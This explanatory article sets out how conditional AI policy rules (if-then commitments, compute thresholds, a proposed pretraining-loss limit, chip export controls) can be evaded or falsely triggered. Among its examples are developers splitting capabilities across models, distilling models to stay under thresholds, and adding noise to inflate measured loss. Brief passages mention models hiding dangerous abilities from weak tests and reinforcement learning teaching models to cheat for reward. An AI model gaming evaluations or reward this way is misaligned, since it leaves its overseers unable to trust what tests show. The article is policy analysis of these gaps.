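# How conditional commitments in AI policy are evaded or set off by technicalities

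## What a conditional commitment is and where it can fail

A conditional commitment is a promise or rule that requires a specified response once a stated condition holds. Tax codes, treaties and export controls have long relied on such rules. Since 2023, governments and companies have applied them to artificial intelligence (AI), where they are usually called "if-then commitments". For example, a company promises to halt development if a model becomes dangerous enough, or a state requires a report if a developer trains a model on a large enough scale. Because these rules depend on their exact wording, someone can comply with the wording in a way that defeats the rule's purpose.

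An American customs dispute shows how a company can try to evade a condition through a technicality. The United States charges a 25% duty on imported cargo vans, and 2.5% on vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". From 2009 Ford shipped Transit Connect vans from Turkey with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. After the vans cleared customs, but before they left the port, workers removed the second-row seats and fixed a steel panel over the footwell, turning the vehicles into two-seat cargo vans. The seats were recycled or thrown away. According to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), Ford built each van to order, and a digit in the vehicle identification number identified which ones to convert at the port. Ford also kept making the temporary seats cheaper, dropping the headrests and some of the wires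 that support a passenger's back.

### The six parts, and how each one fails

A conditional commitment has six parts. The first three make up the trigger, the condition that brings the response into force. They are the measured quantity, such as revenue or a test score; the threshold, which is the value at which the condition is met; and the unit of count, which is whatever the rule treats as one thing when it measures, such as one van, one company or one training run. The other three parts are a decider, who rules on whether the trigger has been met; a required response, with a deadline; and terms of exit or amendment, which set out how the party bound by the rule may leave it or rewrite it.

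A hypothetical AI company has a pause rule. If its safety team judges that any of the company's models has answered 60% of the questions on a biological-weapons test correctly, the company will stop training that model within 30 days and will resume only with adequate safeguards. The board may amend the rule.

The commitment depends on a test score, but the company fears a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon, and the score can be a misleading sign of that ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, warned that a model which seems to lack a dangerous ability may show it once testers prompt it differently, train it a little further or give it tools. A tester who makes little effort can therefore get a low score from a dangerous model. If the model scores 59%, just below the threshold, the commitment does not require the company to act, though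 nobody thinks one percentage point separates a safe model from a dangerous one.

The phrase "any of its models" applies the commitment to each model separately, so a company can split a capability between models. It could train one model in chemistry and another in biology, each scoring 45%, and sell a product that sends each question to the model better suited to answer it. The user would get the combined ability, but neither model would trigger the commitment.

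The person who decides whether the condition has been met works for the company whose product launch depends on the answer. If a model scores 58% or 63% depending on how graders treat half-right answers, and the threshold falls between the two, the safety team can choose the result the company prefers without lying. Vaguer wording leaves more room for such choices. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, quoted company thresholds that depended on phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". He argued that such wording did little harm while models failed even easy tests, but would leave a lot of room for interpretation once they passed those tests.

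The promised response can also achieve little. Thirty days may be long enough to finish the training run, and "that model" does not cover a successor that the company starts the next day under a new name. Finally, the board can raise the threshold from 60% to 80% the day before the results arrive, and the company will still have technically kept its promise.

### Evasion, false triggers and the question of legality

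Evasion here means deliberately keeping the trigger unmet, or making the required response empty, while the thing the rule targets continues. It may be legal or illegal. A false trigger is the opposite failure, in which the condition is technically met but the danger or event it was meant to detect is absent. Suppose the test questions leak onto the web and the invented company's model memorises them. The model scores 70%, and the company must stop training it even though the model could not help anyone build anything. Karnofsky noted that test designers work to keep their questions off the public web for this reason. The two failures are connected because a company that has twice halted training over false triggers has a reasonable argument for loosening the rule.

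Evasion can be lawful, arguable or plainly illegal, and the Ford case involves all three. A lawful workaround complies with the rule on any fair reading. American customs law allows some of these workarounds, known as "tariff engineering". Officials classify goods in the condition in which they arrive, so an importer may design a product to qualify for a lower duty. CM Trade Law's *Ford Prevails at CIT in Tariff Engineering Case* (2017) reports that customs officials contrast this with an "improper artifice or disguise".

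The dispute over Ford's seats was a disputed reading, in which the sides agree on the facts but disagree about what the words require. The Court of International Trade considered the van as it arrived, with a cheap seat installed, and ruled for Ford in 2017. The Federal Circuit reversed that ruling in June 2019. It conceded that much of the van's structure, including a chassis shared with the Ford Focus, pointed to a passenger vehicle. But it held that "principally designed for" requires considering intended use, and Ford had always intended to scrap the seats. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Ford then settled for $365 million, about half of it unpaid duty and the rest penalties, without admitting liability, according to Trade Law Daily's *Ford to Pay 365M to Settle Customs Violations Charges on Cargo Vans* (2024).

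In an open breach, the condition is met and the party fails to respond or misreports the facts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty* records that the government also accused Ford of under-declaring the value of some vans. If a court had found this to be true, no reading of the tariff would have excused it, but the case settled before any court ruled on the point.

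Fifteen years passed between the first imports and the payment. That delay is tolerable for a customs duty, because the state can collect the money late and add a penalty. But no one can enforce a pause in AI development after the time for it has passed, so a dispute over what a commitment means may do as much damage as an open breach if it takes years to resolve.

### The case for promising conditionally

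Because conditional commitments can fail in so many ways, a government might prefer to require safeguards from the start. Karnofsky made the main argument against this in September 2024, when he judged that even the best models probably could not yet help many more people deploy catastrophic weapons. The safeguards he had in mind are expensive and slow to build. They include reliable protection against "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules, and security strong enough to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Requiring these safeguards for harmless models slows useful technology, but a developer who waits for a dangerous model to start work will be too late. Under a conditional commitment, developers prepare now and take on the full burden only if the danger appears.

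A conditional commitment can cost less than adopting a safeguard immediately. Suppose the safeguard costs $100 million and there is a 20% chance that the dangerous ability ever arrives. Promising to adopt the safeguard only if the ability arrives costs $20 million on average, plus testing and preparation, instead of $100 million. The saving is real only if the trigger fires when it should. If the company evades the commitment, it pays only for the tests and the public remains exposed to the danger. Frequent false triggers push the average cost back towards $100 million.

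Karnofsky gave the example of a model that could advise a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. If the advice would give that person a substantial chance (for instance, above 10%) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer could release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and could store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer unable to do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it. Because no test can settle exactly whether a model has this ability, he suggested that developers act when tests show the ability is near, without waiting for proof that it is present. This buffer catches more real dangers but also causes more false triggers.

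He also saw a political advantage. People who expect dangerous models soon can sign the same commitment as people who think they will never arrive, because the second group expects to pay for little beyond testing. A company with a written condition can also use it to plan ahead, for example by hiring security staff years before it needs them.

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thought regulation, probably with international coordination, would have to follow. He also accepted that early commitments might include an escape clause that applies if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause protects careful developers from being overtaken, but it also lets every signatory abandon its commitment based on its own judgment of a competitor. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married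 to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose framework he described, and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The AI triggers on the books in December 2026

Most legal triggers for AI start from the amount of calculation used to train a model. In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts its weights until it performs well. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of these operations in training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would be the car's speed. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten million billion billion operations. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training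 and others can check it afterwards, though rules differ on which calculations to include. The article treats a compute threshold as a filter that selects models for closer examination, since compute is only a rough guide to danger.

Companies mostly tie their conditional commitments to what a model can do. They set these out in safety frameworks, which are published documents stating which model capabilities call for which safeguards. In the versions that Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI graded its models from "low" to "critical" in four areas of risk and committed not to further develop any model still rated "critical" after safeguards. Google DeepMind also defined critical levels of capability, but decided case by case which safeguards each one called for.

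| Rule | Trigger | Main response | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities | Notify the European Commission within two weeks; assess and reduce systemic risks | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Incident reports within 15 days; a published safety framework from the larger developers | In force since January 2026 |
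| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027; registration open |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Signed July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Company safety frameworks | Capability thresholds that each company sets | Safeguards, or in some versions a halt | In use; each company can amend its own |

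Two of the four laws do not yet bind anyone. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) gives the dates for the American states, except those for the Illinois signature and audits, which come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Triggers of this kind can also disappear quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first compute threshold, and President Trump revoked the order on entering office. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier state bill with its own threshold. Company promises are no more durable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, as The Next Web reported that November.

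The European rule has the most provisions for correcting its threshold. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a model that crosses 10^25 FLOP is only presumed to pose systemic risk. *Article 52* lets a provider argue that its model, exceptionally, does not, which can correct a false trigger. The Commission can also designate a model that never crossed the threshold, so a provider gains less by stopping just short of it. The Commission can amend the threshold itself, too. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, because tens of models would soon pass a figure dating from 2023, and that the Commission had made no commitment.

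The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models for the Commission, took up its enforcement powers on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand information and access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, also from the Commission, presents these powers as a fallback for when technical talks with the provider are not enough. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*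 (2026).

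## What the trigger measures: training compute and prediction error

A government that fears AI-designed weapons would like its rule to depend on a model's ability to help build them. Nobody can observe that ability before training, and testing for it afterwards takes experts, who often disagree. Lawmakers therefore use a proxy, a quantity that is easier to measure and usually rises with the danger. Most have chosen training compute, partly because developers can estimate it in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that more compute has generally produced more capable models, and that outsiders such as cloud companies can check the total without seeing trade secrets. It also notes that compute costs money, so the rule applies to companies that can afford to comply.

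The link between compute and capability is based on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and training compute. These relationships hold for models built in similar ways. When developers find better methods, the same compute yields a more capable model, and some models that the drafters meant to cover start to fall below a fixed threshold. This happens without any bad faith, but a company that wants to avoid regulation can also choose the same methods on purpose. Outsiders will struggle to tell the two cases apart because nearly everything that saves compute also saves money.

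### Working out the compute of a training run

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6ND

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers (mostly weights) in the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

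Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 24 trillion tokens takes about 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and N includes only the parameters in use, so a much larger model can have the same N as the 70-billion-parameter one.

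A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run for 30 days. If they achieve 40% of their top speed, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. At 38%, it is 9.85 × 10^24, which puts the model below the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues suggested comparing the two methods to check what developers declare.

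### How capability rises while the count stays low

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable without a matching increase in the compute counted toward a threshold. The paper cautions that its estimates of the compute saved come from experiments designed for other purposes.

The simplest way to avoid crossing a training-compute threshold is fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. Suppose a developer has a model just under the threshold and wants a better one, but training a larger model from scratch would cross it. The developer instead continues training the old model on general data, in a second run that also stays under the threshold. If the rule applies to each run separately, neither one triggers it.

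President Biden's executive order did not specify whether to add such runs together. The EU AI Act refers to "cumulative" compute, which its preamble describes as including pre-training (the long first stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's SB 53 also counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The state's vetoed SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already over 10^26 FLOP.

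Adding up the runs still treats every operation as equally useful. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute. The extra compute went into reasoning training, which rewards a model for working through problems to the right answer. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and o1 scored 77%, although o1 also used more computation on each answer. A developer whose model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP could add 10% in reasoning training and finish at 9.9 × 10^24, still under the EU threshold with every operation counted.

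A different problem arises when one company fine-tunes a model that another company built. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company making the change normally becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of its own, if the change uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the model with 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, that means more than 2.1 × 10^24. (Several companies could also divide the work among themselves.)

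Pistillo and Villalobos had recommended a lower threshold for counting fine-tuning, at 15%. In the scaling data they used, prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Cutting the error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation, therefore takes 14.4% more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144). A third more compute cuts the error by about 4%, so a company could make a measurable improvement without becoming a provider under the Commission's rule. Both thresholds exclude ordinary fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1% of the original compute. Regulators could hardly track all of it, since a single website listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

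Distillation can save far more compute. It trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", so the student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos collected results ranging from a 60% saving to a fiftyfold one, and used roughly tenfold as a working figure. The savings shrink when the new model has to outperform the old one, so distillation is better suited to matching frontier models than to surpassing them. In one study of reinforcement learning, reusing an earlier system cut compute by a factor of ten to fifteen when the new system only had to match it, and by two to five when it had to surpass it.

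A company could also train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it off the market and sell only a student model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. The AI Act does not mention distillation. If the teacher generates text to train the student, that text is synthetic data and the compute used to generate it counts, but the act leaves open whether the compute used to train the teacher counts too. SB 53 covers modifications to "a preceding foundation model", a phrase that does not fit a newly trained student well. The company would still be a frontier developer because of its teacher, but duties tied to the release of a frontier model might not apply to the student.

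Pistillo and Villalobos proposed either regulating every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, or multiplying a student's training compute by ten because a model that learns from a teacher needs less compute. Under the second proposal, a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 2 × 10^25. That would expose some disguised large models but also cause false triggers, because many students learn little from their teachers.

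In model expansion, a developer enlarges a small trained model, for example by adding layers, and then continues training. The larger model starts from what the small one learned, which saves an estimated 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train it from scratch. If that saving holds after counting the small model's own training, even the lowest estimate would reduce a 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP training run to 9.6 × 10^24. The EU's cumulative count should include both stages, and SB 53's reference to material modifications appears to do the same. Neither law adds back the saved compute, so an accurately counted total below the threshold creates no duty.

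The remaining route is to move computation from training to use. A small model can write out long chains of reasoning, or make many attempts at a question and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each answer can usually replace a 100-fold increase in training compute, and that in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. By the first estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26.

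Neither the EU threshold nor California's counts the computation a model uses to answer questions. But the company pays for that computation with every answer, and an answer that used to cost one cent would cost between $1 and $10. That makes the method unattractive for serving millions of customers, though it would hardly deter someone who needs a few dozen good answers about a pathogen. Tools also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI gave the example of Claude Code, software that makes Anthropic's Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to other programs and data.

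### What belongs in the total

Even a developer that isn't trying to avoid the rule has to decide what compute to count. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training it, according to Epoch AI. The EU counts that compute, but the Biden order did not. Epoch AI also found that existing rules left out the compute used to build reward models, separate models that reinforcement learning often uses to grade the main model's answers. Erben and colleagues recommended counting all compute that directly contributes to the released model's parameters unless a clear rule excludes it.

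Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warned that such ambiguities could become loopholes and proposed seven principles for accounting standards, partly to avoid discouraging safety work. A developer at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP who adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP of training to make the model refuse dangerous requests crosses the EU threshold, and could have stayed under it by doing less of that training. Exempting safety training would remove that incentive, but it would give developers a reason to describe as much of their training as possible as safety training.

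By December 2026, training compute had become a less reliable guide to a model's capability. That month, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The largest models may have exceeded that amount, but several of the year's strongest models apparently fell below the compute threshold that California uses to define a frontier model.

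McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a training compute threshold of 10^25 for large developers, and McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic is keeping its compute count low to escape the rule.

Compute is still useful for the narrower purpose of choosing which models to examine. Epoch AI noted that it allows comparisons between companies, and expected the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold only to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to have crossed the EU's threshold, close to that target. The Commission would have to adjust the threshold as methods improve to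 keep the number in that range.

### A limit on prediction error

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, or the closely related perplexity, and use the results to set shared safety standards. Both measures fall with better training methods as well as with larger training runs.

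During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text by giving a probability to every possible token. To calculate its loss, developers take a text the model has not seen and note the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and better predictions lower both. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

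OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. The best argument for measuring loss is that it registers such an acceleration whatever the cause, whereas a compute threshold would register it only if OpenAI had used more compute. A loss measure would also keep working if AI systems took over the research and found better methods faster than people could follow.

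Pachocki expected models to gain new and transformative abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross these limits until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone was a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The proposal settles little beyond the main quantity to measure. It leaves the industry to agree on the first limit, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, noted that it does not specify who would judge compliance.

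### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

The measure stops at the end of pre-training, so it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside the same models' scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), listed these figures:

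| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with almost identical losses. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's data show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss could therefore have allowed nearly three years of progress in reasoning.

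Kaplan also argued that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model, according to *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would have a reason to report a high one. Larsen and colleagues gave the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single "Z" in the test text makes its loss infinite, however capable it is otherwise.

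A subtler method would be to add a little noise to the model's predictions, so that every correct token receives 10% less probability. This raises the loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If the limit prohibited a loss below 0.70, a model at 0.65 would then measure 0.755 and comply. The company could remove the noise after the measurement. Larsen and colleagues thought that competent auditors would catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. They were less sure that auditors could agree on what counts as a trick if a company had changed its training objective for reasons other than evading the limit.

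Companies that measure honestly can also report different losses for equally good models, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. For example, two models might each have a total loss of 1,200 on the same passage. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,500 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.8. If the other's splits it into 2,000, the loss is 0.6, and only the second model falls below a limit of 0.70. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues thought a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the companies.

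Kaplan's remaining objection was that developers who could not improve pre-training because of a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and it can learn to collect the reward by cheating if a task is badly designed. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on loss might therefore slow AI development but make each new model less trustworthy.

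### How much a limit on loss could slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress such a limit would leave untouched. The analysis covered 19 reasoning models with freely downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured capability with Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale. (Anthropic's internal index adds tests of its own, so its scores are not directly comparable with these, according to an online profile titled *Epoch AI*.)

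Ivanov fitted an equation that predicts a model's score from its release date and its loss before reasoning training, adjusting for differences in tokens. According to the equation, scores at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the overall improvement in the best open-weight models, which was 13.3 points a year. If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

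Ivanov was far from certain that the result would hold under a limit on pre-training. The developers in the sample faced no such limit, and with one they would move researchers and computing power to the later stages, where progress could then speed up. The sample was also small, with 19 models over 18 months. The estimate sometimes shifted noticeably when Ivanov used models from only one company, though the error range still included 52% in every variant. Critics had suggested that OpenAI's losses fell partly because newer models train on more code, the kind of text OpenAI used for the measurement, but Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and a mixture of other texts.

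Larsen and colleagues supported a limit on loss despite its weaknesses, as long as a reasonable third party judged compliance. They expected companies to notice the worst tricks and tighten the standard over time. They worried most that researchers would keep finding better training methods during the pause without using them. Capabilities could then jump quickly if a company broke the limit or a thief passed the methods to a competitor. Larsen and colleagues therefore preferred to restrict research on pre-training methods too.

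In addition to loss, Kaplan proposed tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each measures the danger more directly than loss does, but is harder to reduce to a number that competing companies would accept.

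## Chips designed to fall just under export-control limits

In October 2022, the United States began restricting exports of AI chips to China based on the chips' performance, so chip makers have had more time to design around limits than AI developers have had to design around compute thresholds. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the limits, and a seller needs a licence for any chip that reaches them. For most of the time since, the bureau has reviewed applications for China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it normally refuses them. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, responded to the first two sets of limits with new chips that stayed just below them.

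### Slower connections: the A800 and H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set the first limits, which covered a chip only if it met two conditions. Its processing score, the number of operations per second (in trillions) multiplied by the length of each operation in bits, had to be 4,800 or more. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Bandwidth matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave the chips idle part of the time.

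Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a bandwidth of exactly 600 GB/s. Because the rule applied only to chips that met both, Nvidia could avoid it by lowering one. About a month after the rule came out, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the A100's processing speed but a bandwidth of 400 GB/s. It then made the H800 by changing its newer H100 in the same way. The H800 had a processing score of about 15,800 and could calculate three times as fast as the A100, which Nvidia could no longer sell to China without a licence.

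The slower connections reduced training speed, but good engineering could recover some of the loss. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software that kept the chips calculating while they exchanged data.

Both redesigns were lawful on any fair reading of the rule. Unlike Ford's temporary seats, which the company removed after customs, the A800's lower bandwidth was still in place when the chip reached the buyer. Smuggling clearly breaks the rule. In one current case, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is under scrutiny over alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026).

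### New limits and the H20

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It explained that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications, the trade publication Export Compliance Daily reported. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the new rule dropped the bandwidth limit that Nvidia had designed its products for China around. The rule kept the processing score, under the name total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure, performance density.

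TPP accounts for the bit length of each operation because a chip can perform more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 whether it is measured on 16-bit numbers (about 148 trillion operations a second) or 8-bit numbers (about 296 trillion).

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the bureau wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones. If Nvidia had cut the A100 in half, each half would have had a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but the same density of about 6.0, because the area would have halved too.

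Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needs a licence if it meets the conditions in any row of this table. The lower limits also appear in the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

| TPP | Performance density | The H20 (TPP 2,368, density 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | TPP too low |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Density too low |
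| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | TPP too low by 32 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Density too low by 0.3 |

The H20's density was low because Nvidia kept the H100's piece of silicon, about 814 square millimetres, and disabled most of its computing power. The same TPP on 740 square millimetres or less would have reached the density limit of 3.2. A manufacturer can therefore satisfy a density limit by leaving silicon unused, although it still has to pay for that silicon.

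The H20 was much worse than the H100 for training, but not for answering questions. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and the H20's memory ran at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. For a 70-gigabyte model, that allows a single user at most 57 tokens per second on an H20 and 48 on an H100. Processing speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once. The 2023 limits did not cover memory speed, which became more important as developers built models that reason at length before answering.

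### A gaming card caught by the rule

The 2023 limits also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games with a TPP of about 5,300. CSET noted that the rule now covered high-performing gaming chips and slower data-centre chips, as well as those needed to train frontier models. The rule was a false trigger for someone in Shanghai who wanted the card to play games. But the same card can run AI software, and a buyer could physically install hundreds of them in a server room.

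The bureau tried to separate gaming chips from data-centre chips. It exempted chips that were not "designed or marketed" for data centres, as long as their TPP stayed below 4,800. For more powerful gaming chips, it created an exception that required advance notification, which Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes. Nvidia then produced the RTX 4090D, which had about 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and a TPP of about 4,700, so it needed neither a licence nor a notification.

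The 4090D's performance density was about 7.7, so the rule would have restricted the same chip if Nvidia had designed or marketed it for data centres. Like the tariff on Ford's vans, the exemption depends on a product's intended use, and the seller controls much of the evidence of that use.

Complicated limits can also restrict trade that they do not cover. One commenter on the 2022 rule warned the bureau that companies without specialist knowledge would refuse legitimate sales to be safe. The bureau disagreed that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it simplified the calculations. It was less willing to give companies more time to adjust, arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile components and equipment before the restrictions began.

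### Licences for the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, although the chip was still below the published limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, and few bought it.

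President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in exchange for a 25% fee and that rival chip maker AMD could sell its MI325X on the same terms, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The H200 matches the H100's processing speed and has better memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. Applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is closer to the limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s. Unlike the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under a limit, these chips were already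 on sale, and the bureau seems to have set the limits to fit them.

Several conditions make the H20 strategy hard to repeat under these limits. The chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, which rules out a version designed later for China. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Exports to China also cannot exceed half the number of units shipped to American customers.

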